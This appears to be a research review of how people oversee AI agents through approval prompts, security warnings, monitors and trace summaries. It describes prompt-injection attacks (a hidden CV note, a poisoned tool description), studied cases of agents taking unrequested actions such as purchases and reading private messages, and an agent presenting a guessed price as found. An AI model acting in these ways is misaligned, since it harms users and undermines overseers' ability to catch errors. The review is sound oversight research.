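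Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two displays meant to help pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. Nine pilots had a status display showing where the ice was, nine had a command display showing how to respond, and nine had neither. The displays were right 70% of the time.

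Pilots did better with either display than with none when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. Bragg, Sarter and colleagues report that pilots stalled the aircraft 30% of the time without a display, 18% of the time with correct information and 89% of the time with incorrect information. These figures don't separate the two displays. If they held for every approach, a display that was right 70% of the time would raise the stall rate from 30% to about 39%. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without a display.

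Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better than commands in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues add that a command may be better in an emergency such as a stall, when the pilot has to act immediately, even if the action is sometimes wrong.

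The difference probably arises because a status display leaves the pilot to choose the response. A pilot who reads that the ice is on the tail may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as if it were there. An instruction is harder to check this way, because the pilot would first have to work out what condition would justify it.

An approval prompt already contains something like a command, because it proposes an action. Adding the agent's recommendation to approve gives the overseer little more to check. In the example of the 14 branches, the status information would be that three of them contain work that exists nowhere else. But pilots also performed worse with wrong status information than with none, so its source matters. An agent that has misunderstood which branches are safe to delete will probably describe them wrongly too.

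Sarter later tested a way to show pilots when to doubt the aid. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with a system that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the system's overall reliability. The other half also saw its confidence at each moment. They had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the system's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response if that response wasn't working.

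This fits the result for the doctors who saw a traffic light beside each of ChatGPT's recommendations. But an overseer might benefit less than the pilots did. A pilot who follows bad advice can feel the aircraft respond badly and try something else, while an overseer who approves a deletion may not be able to undo it.

Pilots may also need help before there is anything to approve. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes research on diversions, in which a flight has to land somewhere other than planned. Pilots keep a backup plan ready even when nothing is wrong, and unobtrusive hints that helped them do this looked promising. Few studies have compared such hints with recommendations.

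### Accepting or rejecting an agent's plan

Experiments with unmanned vehicles are closer to the approval of agent actions, because a software agent proposes a plan and a person decides whether to use it. Many of them follow the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It divides what an agent can show into three levels, illustrated here with an invented search of a harbour:

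| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing or proposes to do | Send boat 2 to the harbour |
| 2 | Why | Boat 2 is the closest with a working camera |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | Arrival in 12 minutes, or up to 20 if the current is strong |

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people act as an operator directing several kinds of vehicle. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level, so an operator who always followed it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

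Operators performed better when the agent showed them more information, and they trusted it more and found it easier to use. Their workload and response times didn't increase, although earlier research had found that transparency took extra effort. Operators could have performed better by accepting more of the right plans, rejecting more of the wrong ones, or both. Greater trust would probably help them accept right plans but not reject wrong ones.

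The experiment also used a kind of mistake that an agent's reasons can readily expose. The agent went wrong because it had not considered outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence. An operator who had that information and could see the agent's reasons had a chance of noticing the omission. Similarly, if the user in the example of the 14 branches had meant only those on their own machine, they would see the misunderstanding immediately if the agent said it had taken "old branches" to include those on the server. The agent's reasons are therefore most useful when the overseer knows something the agent doesn't, and users usually know more than the agent about what they want.

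The evidence on showing uncertainty is less consistent. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated an interface based on the same model, people seemed to find the interface less usable when it displayed uncertainty, yet they performed better and relied more on its key parts. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding uncertainty didn't increase operators' trust further, and that greater transparency need not mean more work. The lack of extra trust isn't necessarily a failure, since average trust can stay the same when operators trust some plans more and others less.

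These experiments gave people a small set of possibilities. The simulated aircraft had ice on the wings, ice on the tail or no ice, and once trained pilots knew which, they could choose from a few known responses. The operators in Mercado and colleagues' study chose between two plans. A coding agent can propose almost any command, and its user may not know what the command does or what else the agent could have tried. The designer of an approval prompt therefore can't give each possible problem its own place on the screen, as a cockpit display can. Someone has to work out which of an action's many effects matter, and then describe them in terms the user understands.

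### Getting people to read a security warning

Computer users, unlike pilots, have usually had no training in the decisions that security warnings require. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing a warning's design could make people notice the fact that should determine their choice. The researchers recruited people online to review three games on different websites. They secretly ran the third site, where participants saw what looked like a Windows prompt to install Microsoft's Silverlight, a browser plugin. The prompt listed the publisher as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others.

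The 2,277 people who reached this window each saw one version of it. Some versions only made the publisher's name more prominent. Others made people wait or do something with the name before they could choose to install, but always let them cancel immediately. The table shows seven of the twelve designs, with *d′* calculated from the installation rates.

| Design | Installed from Microsoft | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | *d′* |
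|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary window | 63.4% | 60.9% | 0.1 |
| Pop-up asking people to look at the name | 68.2% | 54.6% | 0.4 |
| Name in yellow on black | 64.5% | 39.4% | 0.6 |
| Highlight that moves to the name, with a five-second delay | 59.6% | 31.3% | 0.7 |
| Name that reappears gradually over four seconds | 55.7% | 29.8% | 0.7 |
| Moving highlight, then a swipe of the mouse across the name | 67.4% | 31.6% | 0.9 |
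| Retyping the name | 59.5% | 32.3% | 0.7 |

With the ordinary window, people were almost as likely to install software from the fake publisher as from the real one, Microsoft. The last four designs cut installations from the fake publisher roughly in half but affected installations from Microsoft much less, so they made people better at telling the two apart as well as more cautious. An earlier redesign by some of the same researchers followed warning guidelines and improved people's responses, but didn't help them distinguish high risks from low ones.

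People sometimes noticed the misspelled name and still installed the software. Of the 31 people who installed the fake software in the retyping version, 23 later picked "Miicr0s0ft" out of a list. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling and installed the software anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. The researchers tried adding a line saying that the software was too new for antivirus programs to recognise, but this did worse than most of the designs in the table. They didn't test telling people that the misspelling meant someone might be impersonating Microsoft. An overseer may similarly read that an agent will "force-push" some code without realising that this can overwrite other people's work.

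The researchers repeated the test with 573 people and a game that asked for permission either to store a website cookie, a small harmless file, or to access every file on the computer. Lengthening the delay from five seconds to ten reduced approval of the dangerous request from 27% to 19%, but approval of the harmless one also fell, from 36% to 24%. The extra wait seems to have put people off both requests without helping them tell which was dangerous. Each of these groups had fewer than 40 people. Only retyping did significantly better than the ordinary window, and only when the researchers left out people who had knowingly granted the dangerous permission.

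### When people have seen the same prompt before

People who keep seeing similar warnings without coming to harm tend to stop paying attention to them, an effect psychologists call habituation. To produce it quickly, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked another 872 people to answer the same question box as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, one line of text showed how many boxes they had dismissed. After the habituation period, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early.

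With the ordinary box, 14% of people followed the instruction the first time it appeared, and 61% never did. Putting the line in yellow on black hardly helped, with 15% following the instruction the first time, although the same emphasis had worked well on people who saw only one security warning. When people had to retype the line, 73% followed the instruction the first time. With the other designs that made people wait or interact with the line, between 43% and 59% did.

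Part of this advantage may come from annoyance, because people who had to wait or type every time had a stronger reason to try the "No" button as soon as it became available. They also answered fewer boxes than people who saw the ordinary version, so they had less chance to become habituated. The researchers tested this second possibility by ending the habituation period after 22 boxes for some people with the ordinary or yellow-on-black versions, about as many as the slower designs allowed. Only 13% and 19% of them followed the instruction immediately.

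In *Harder to Ignore* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment and added groups with little habituation. With the ordinary box, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third with more habituation. Some of the designs that delayed people also became less effective, but the two that made people interact with the text itself did not.

Changing a warning's appearance is less intrusive. Anthony Vance, who studies why people ignore security alerts, has found that small but noticeable changes make the alerts harder to ignore, according to CIO's *How to make PC security alerts better* (2017). But in earlier work that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite, people who paid more attention to a new design went back to ignoring the old one when it returned.

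Forcing people to interact with part of a prompt has two drawbacks for overseers of AI agents. First, it takes time. People's first swipe took a median of 37 seconds. Practice brought this below five, but the swipe still added 3 to 4 seconds to every box. That may be acceptable before an agent deletes a database, but less so for a user who answers prompts all day. Second, the designer has to know in advance which field matters. In the supplier invoice case, an overseer could carefully retype the auditor's address and the name report.csv and still not learn what the file contains.

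Getting people to pay attention to a warning is also not enough if they think it is pointless. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues note in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that even experts dismiss warnings they understand if they consider them unimportant.

### Microsoft's checklist for security warnings

In 2011, three members of Microsoft's usable security team published a short set of rules for warnings. Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack, in *Helping Engineers Design NEAT Security Warnings*, recount that a group of the company's experts had first written 24 pages with 68 pieces of advice. Engineers had no time to read them, so the team reduced the main points to four words. A warning should be:

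- **Necessary.** It should interrupt the user only if the system can't safely act by itself or put off the decision.
- **Explained.** It should describe the decision and give the user everything needed to make it well.
- **Actionable.** The user should have realistic steps for reaching the right answer, whether or not there is an attack.
- **Tested.** The designers should have many people look at it and run formal usability tests.

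A second acronym, SPRUCE, lists what the explanation should contain. The right-hand column below applies it to the invented deletion of 14 branches:

| Item | What the warning should give | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The program that raised the question, and the thing it asks the user to trust | Your coding agent wants to run a command that deletes branches on the shared server |
| Process | Steps towards a good decision, and what the user may know that would help | Look at the three branches listed below, or ask the colleague who wrote them |
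| Risk | What could happen if the user decides wrongly | Your colleague could lose work permanently |
| Unique knowledge | What the user knows and the system doesn't | Did you mean only the branches on your own machine? |
| Choices | The options, what each will do, and a recommendation, usually the safer option | Block (recommended), delete the other 11, or delete all 14 |
| Evidence | Facts that should affect the decision | Three of the 14 branches contain work that exists nowhere else |

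In an earlier version of the paper, Reeder and colleagues used eight items and listed the options, their consequences and the recommendation separately. They report that engineers remembered the acronym NEAT, or at least that there was an acronym, but they don't report testing whether warnings that followed the advice led to better decisions.

The experiments with pilots and warnings tested parts of the list. They most clearly support the item on evidence, but also show its limits. The paper's own example of evidence is a program's publisher, which most people overlooked in the ordinary installation window. The work on habituation supports showing only necessary warnings, because each needless one makes the next easier to ignore. The line about antivirus software was a weak test of stating the risk. These experiments didn't separately test the items on source, process or unique knowledge,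 though Mercado and colleagues' operators relied on things the agent didn't know.

The advice to recommend an option needs the most care. Pilots did worst when a command was wrong, and an agent that asks for approval is in effect recommending its own action. Under Microsoft's advice, the recommended option is usually the safer one, but people would probably learn to ignore a prompt that always recommends blocking. If the recommendation varies, the overseer needs to see the facts behind it to notice when it is wrong.

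Many approval prompts would fail the requirement to be actionable, which is demanding because it covers both harmless and harmful cases, as the two approval rates do. The bare prompt for `npm test` fails it, but a link to the script, with any recent changes marked, would give the developer a way to check.

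## Experiments on approving or blocking agent actions

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported a fairly direct test of Microsoft's advice to put evidence in a warning. In their experiment, 80 people approved or blocked actions that an AI agent proposed. Each person used one of four approval prompts, which differed in how much information they showed.

### Adding facts to the prompt

The supplier invoice case comes from this study. The request to email report.csv passes every check on the action itself, but it completes something the user forbade. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request. Two thirds of the bad actions in the experiment were cumulative.

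| Prompt | What it shows | What a reviewer would see in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | The agent wants to email a file to the auditor |
| Exact action | The tool's actual inputs as well | The file is report.csv, and the auditor's address is correct |
| Chronological log | The user's original restriction and every earlier event as well, in order | The user said totals only, and one of the listed events is the selection of raw rows |
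| Consequence statement | The same facts as the log, arranged around their combined effect | The attachment came from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give it to the auditor |

Twenty people used each prompt. After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions, half of them about bad actions, for a total of 960 decisions. The results below include *d′*, calculated from the two approval rates.

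| Prompt | Unsafe approvals | Legitimate approvals | *d′* | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33.2 seconds |

With each fuller prompt, people got better at telling legitimate actions from unsafe ones, but also somewhat more inclined to block. Approvals of unsafe actions were about 31 percentage points lower with the consequence statement than with the conventional prompt, and approvals of legitimate actions were about 6 points lower.

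Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt. The log added both the user's restriction and the agent's history, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of 15 agent systems ask users to approve single commands or calls. These requests are closer to the two weaker prompts than to the log.

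The benefit of arranging the facts is much less certain. People approved 29 of 120 bad actions with the consequence statement and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They estimate that it reduced legitimate approvals by 1.7 points, with an interval from a reduction of 10.9 to an increase of 7.5. The evidence that the statement saved time is slightly stronger. People decided about 5 seconds faster with it than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

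These rates can be compared by applying them to the earlier worked example, in which 2% of actions were harmful and approving everything led to a loss of 40 per 100 actions. Reviewers with the four prompts would reduce that loss to about 30, 27, 25 and 24, not counting their time. This assumes that they would judge as well when bad actions were rare as they did when half were bad, which is doubtful.

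### How the consequence statement works

Hossain and colleagues designed their fullest prompt around four principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The prompt quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Bind the review to the exact action. Separate software records the real tool, file and recipient, and checks again if any of them changes after the review. The agent's own description plays no part.
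3. Compose the consequence. One statement, directly above the buttons, gives the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps that matter.
4. Keep every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the events behind the statement, and the prompt shows missing evidence as missing.

The statement describes the effect but doesn't call it a violation, because a verdict would have given these reviewers a fact that the log lacked. The comparison was supposed to test only the arrangement. The experiment didn't test the four principles separately.

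The consequence statement did not help with violations that depended on several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with the statement and 7 of 30 with the log. For example, if an agent copies raw rows into a spreadsheet, turns the spreadsheet into a slide and archives the slide, a sentence that links the rows to the archive leaves the reviewer to work out the steps in between. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation may work better. However, 30 decisions are too few to show that the statement generally fails for such violations.

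The statements in the experiment were also correct. A confident but wrong statement could mislead reviewers, as wrong icing displays misled pilots. Hossain and colleagues call testing this a necessary next step.

### When the monitor loses the restriction or the history

In real use, software would have to work out an action's consequence before a prompt could state it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each call the agent makes and links each new file to everything the agent read to make it. Legitimate totals also come from raw invoice rows, so the monitor has to consider how the agent produced the file as well as what went into it. It then classifies the pending action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

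The monitor caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised false alarms on 5 of 120 acceptable actions. The researchers then removed parts of it:

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations caught | False alarms, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% | 5 |
| Without links between files | 60.0% | 6 |
| Without the user's restriction | 37.5% | 15 |
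| Without the accumulated history | 20.0% | 3 |

Without the user's restriction, the monitor missed more violations and raised three times as many false alarms, so a general idea of which actions are sensitive did not make up for not knowing what this user had forbidden. Without the history, the monitor had little more than the pending call, which doesn't reveal violations that build up over several actions. These results are about software, but a person who lacks the same facts has the same problem. The language-model approvers in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) get the user's restrictions but not the history, since they receive the user's request exactly as typed.

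The monitor can also block actions without anyone's approval. In tests with two small language models as agents, automatic blocking cut the runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When the monitor's records were incomplete, it caught 63.8% of cumulative violations. It also blocked every "unknown", so a much smaller share of legitimate runs finished (76.7%).

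### Actions the user never asked for

An agent can also go beyond a request without breaking any restriction the user stated. Yan (2026) studied this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to planning a trip. The user's requests called for 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond them.

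Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. A typical one was "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip". The prompts didn't recommend an answer or mark which actions went beyond the request.

The 34 people who had to approve or block each action individually allowed 94.1% of the requested actions and 40.3% of the unrequested ones. This gives a *d′* of 1.8, about the same as for the consequence statement, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. People could learn from the plain descriptions what would happen, but they still had to remember what they had asked for. Adding a line to point out that the user hadn't requested the action might have helped, but Yan didn't test this.

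The table also includes 35 people who set standing rules before the day began. Their percentages cover only the times they received a prompt.

| Unrequested action | Approved, asked about every action | Approved, with standing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
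| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 48.4% |

Most people allowed the call to the airport, which sounds helpful and costs nothing. Without it, the approval rate for unrequested actions would be 32%. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a person can be glad to get a call they didn't ask for. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't require it, whether or not the participant wanted it. The participants also had less reason to refuse because the money and messages weren't their own.

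For another 44 people, a language model reviewed the 18 actions first. It let eight requested actions through and asked the participants about the other ten, which included all seven unrequested ones. Unrequested actions therefore made up 70% of their prompts, compared with 39% for people who saw all 18. Participants also knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so a prompt was a reason to be suspicious. Yet they approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, so they don't seem to have become more suspicious.

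### Rules that leave the decision for later

The people with standing rules chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask me first", which left the decision until the assistant asked. They then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about.

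People who chose "never" received no prompts for that category, so the ones who did receive prompts were probably more permissive. This can't be the full explanation, because more unrequested actions went ahead overall in the group with rules. Of 245 unrequested actions, 148 (60.4%) went ahead. Participants approved 133 of these, and their rules automatically allowed the other 15. After adjustment, the blocking rate for unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower among people with rules than among people who decided on every action (interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but found a similar difference among the initial recruits.

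The study can't show why the rules backfired. People may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk. They felt no less in control than the other groups. They also didn't always stick to what they had said before the task. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to a question about a kind of action later received a prompt for it, and 24 of these prompts were approved.

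Rules could have worked better if people had committed to them. Both actions that involved private information were unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything participants had asked for, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They didn't know what would come up that day, though, and a ban on spending would also have stopped the airport ride they needed. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but total time, including setting the rules, didn't clearly fall.

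### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the bad action was rare. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

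Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, close to the 14% who immediately followed the changed instruction in the older experiment on habituation. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that it would have allowed. Anthropic sells the product that includes auto mode and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The company doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this test, so the comparison covers only the unsafe-approval rate. It also doesn't say how the vendor chose when the dangerous command appeared. If testers with long sessions differed from the others, fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

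The test didn't vary the content of the prompt, so it can't show whether a better explanation would have helped. Unlike the email in the invoice case, the command was visibly dangerous, so testers had evidence on the screen that they should block it. They may not have read the command, may not have understood it, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment. A plain statement of the command's effect could have helped testers who didn't understand it, but not those who didn't read the prompt.

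### Warnings that interrupt

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether warnings would help people notice that someone had tampered with their agent. They gave 303 people recruited online a series of tasks to do with an agent, such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs or booking a trip. Every task contained an attack. For example, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of the candidates, and a poisoned tool description led the agent booking the trip to inflate a competitor's price.

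Participants saw one of three warnings. The mildest was a notice at the start, the second was a reminder beside every response, and the third was an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The rates were 8.6% with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. The share who correctly described the attack was 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert.

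The alert worked best where people could easily check the agent's work. Compared with the notice at the start, it raised the noticing rate from 9.8% to 50% for a web search and from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter. The increase was much smaller for travel plans (7.9% to 15%) and email (9.3% to 15%), where Li and colleagues think checking took more effort. Easier checking also helped in the maze experiments.

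People who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more afterwards. Several took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

These results are weaker evidence about approval than the experiments with prompts, because Li and colleagues measured what people noticed, not what they blocked. Every job included an attack, so the alert may have made people more likely to report problems whether or not there were any, though the increase in correct descriptions suggests that it did more than that. The group sizes are also inconsistent. The paper gives about 100 people per warning in its description of the method, but 183, 60 and 60 in the results.

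### Watching an agent use a screen

Some agents operate websites by clicking and typing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how well people oversee these agents on websites designed to manipulate users. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could pause the recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed.

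People did better as overseers than alone on 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation, equally well on four and worse on two. For instance, when a website had already ticked a box that shared the user's data, 80% avoided the trap as overseers and 33% did alone. Each figure comes from only about a dozen people, and some of the overseers' success was due to Operator stopping to ask about several of the riskier steps. Overseers often did well by ending a task when the agent did something unexpected, without identifying the trick.

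Overseeing also narrowed people's attention. Some considered only the product the agent had chosen. The screen showed the agent's plan beside its live actions, and eight people described switching between them. It didn't show why the agent had made its choices, so 13 people had to guess. Tang and colleagues think this took attention away from the website. They recommend showing what the agent inspected and which options it considered, but didn't test whether this would improve decisions.

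A later study of 48 people, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared four ways of overseeing such agents on live websites. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the ones they saw. Interviews suggested that people stepped in when they could recognise a moment as risky, and that having a control available wasn't enough.

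### Why the results differ so much

Depending on the study, people approved between about a quarter and six sevenths of the bad actions, or missed most of the attacks. The studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause, but it does rule out some simple explanations.

| Study | Participants | How common problems were | What was at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 unpaid volunteers | 6 of 12 actions | Nothing real | 24% to 55% of bad actions approved |
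| Yan, people asked about every action | 34 adults outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | Imaginary money and data | 40% of unrequested actions approved |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted command per session | A test environment | 86% approved the command |
| Li and colleagues | 303 people, many in technical jobs | An attack in every job | Simulated work | 75% to 91% noticed nothing |
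| Tang and colleagues | 22 people | A manipulative design in every task | Fictional personal data | Between 25% and 100% avoided each kind |

The most obvious possible explanation is the rarity of bad actions. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command per session, while half the actions in the invoice study were bad. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument with a model of a tiring reviewer, who may read five requests a day carefully but approve a malicious one hidden among 500. That result comes from a simulation, and the experiments with people fit it less well. About 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so growing fatigue explains only part of the failure. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues faced an attack in every job, and most of them still missed it.

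Whether people had something else to do may matter more. The participants who did best with approval prompts had no task other than judging the agent's actions. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding, and the people who missed the attacks were trying to fill a vacancy or plan a journey. One of them said he had been "more focused on solving problems". Most users of an agent also have something else to do.

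A lack of technical knowledge is a less likely explanation. Yan's participants came from outside the software industry and caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, though their prompts were also in plain language. Li and colleagues found that, with the notice at the start, technical professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks and other participants noticed 9.6%.

Participants in these studies had nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful. It isn't clear how much real stakes would help. In the study by Li and colleagues, people rated the medical job as the most serious but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

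The results for the fuller prompts may not fully carry over to everyday use because the prompts take time to review. People spent a median of 33 seconds on each decision with the consequence statement, whereas Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds per action when asked about every action. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour. People would probably stop reading long before then, so a consequence statement is more practical for a few important actions than for every command. To test this directly, researchers could hide one cumulative violation among 50 routine requests, show the statement to half the reviewers, and give all of them other work to finish.

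## Experiments on reviewing an agent's plan, steps and results

An overseer who doesn't want to answer dozens of approval prompts can instead review the agent's plan before it starts, its progress at a few points, or its finished work. They then rely mainly on the agent's trace, which can be far longer than any prompt.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how well people find errors when they review an agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which works in a web browser. Its trace contains the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

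### A guessed ticket price

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged 5 and 2, and planned four visits.

Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. The most common reason, in six cases, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state. Two people noticed that assumption, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching.

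Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. The right answer also depended on what the user wanted. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation.

### Flowcharts, citations and lists of assumptions

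The second study tested three ways to present a trace in shorter form. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and they could still open the full trace. The last column below shows each design applied to the aquarium question.

| Design | What it shows | How the guessed price might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order, linked to screenshots | A step for looking up prices, then a step for the calculation |
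| Citation | The answer and a short justification, with phrases linked to screenshots | A sentence giving the youth price, linked to a page the agent visited |
| Specification | Requirements, ticked if the agent met them, and assumptions that affect the answer | An unticked requirement to find the price, or an estimate listed as an assumption |

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
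|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. But an agent that guesses a price can follow the same steps as one that finds it. Both would open the aquarium's website, look for ticket prices, multiply by four and compare the total with the cost of the passes. Flowcharts of the two runs would look much the same, because the mistake is in how the guessing agent carried out one step. A reasonable process is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, like the fluent rationale in the earlier worked example.

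Overseers can still catch an error by noticing that a step is missing. One participant noticed that an agent looking for hikes recommended by parents had never checked whether the reviewers had children. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent was supposed to copy non-fiction books to a separate sheet but left out that branch of the work. The share of people who caught the error was 67% with a chat record and 100% with a workflow diagram. In the same study, people who looked only at the agent's output caught the error in 1 of 10 cases, while those who also compared sources, such as the output and the original request, caught it in 17 of 23. Participants chose how to check, so those who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with.

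The specification seems the most promising of the three designs, but the second study is weak evidence for it. Each design had its own three questions, two with wrong answers, so the errors may have been easier to spot in some designs than in others. The difference between 39% and 65% is only six correct judgements (9 and 15 out of 23). Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which counted as correct for some questions and not others. The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand, and software might write worse ones.

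The specification also confused some people by separating the facts from the process. Participants went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. On average, they liked the full trace least, but the eight people asked which format would best help them check an answer ranked it first. They did so even though people had missed so much with it in the first study.

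### Faster and more confident

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took people to the relevant text and screenshot. Requirements had a green tick if the agent had met them, a red cross if something contradicted them, and a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether the agent had met them. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

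| | Ordinary trace | Combined interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

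Accuracy rose slightly only because people rejected two fewer right answers with the new interface. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new one, but there were so few participants that this could be chance.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their doubt was a useful sign that an answer needed rechecking. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence when people missed an error only just excludes zero, so a larger study would need to confirm the rise.

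The green ticks may be part of the reason. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the researchers ticked it anyway. A tick therefore looked like confirmation when it only showed that the agent had reported success. The combined interface may also have made less difference because participants could use a browser, and many of them redid the task.

### Taking part in the agent's decisions

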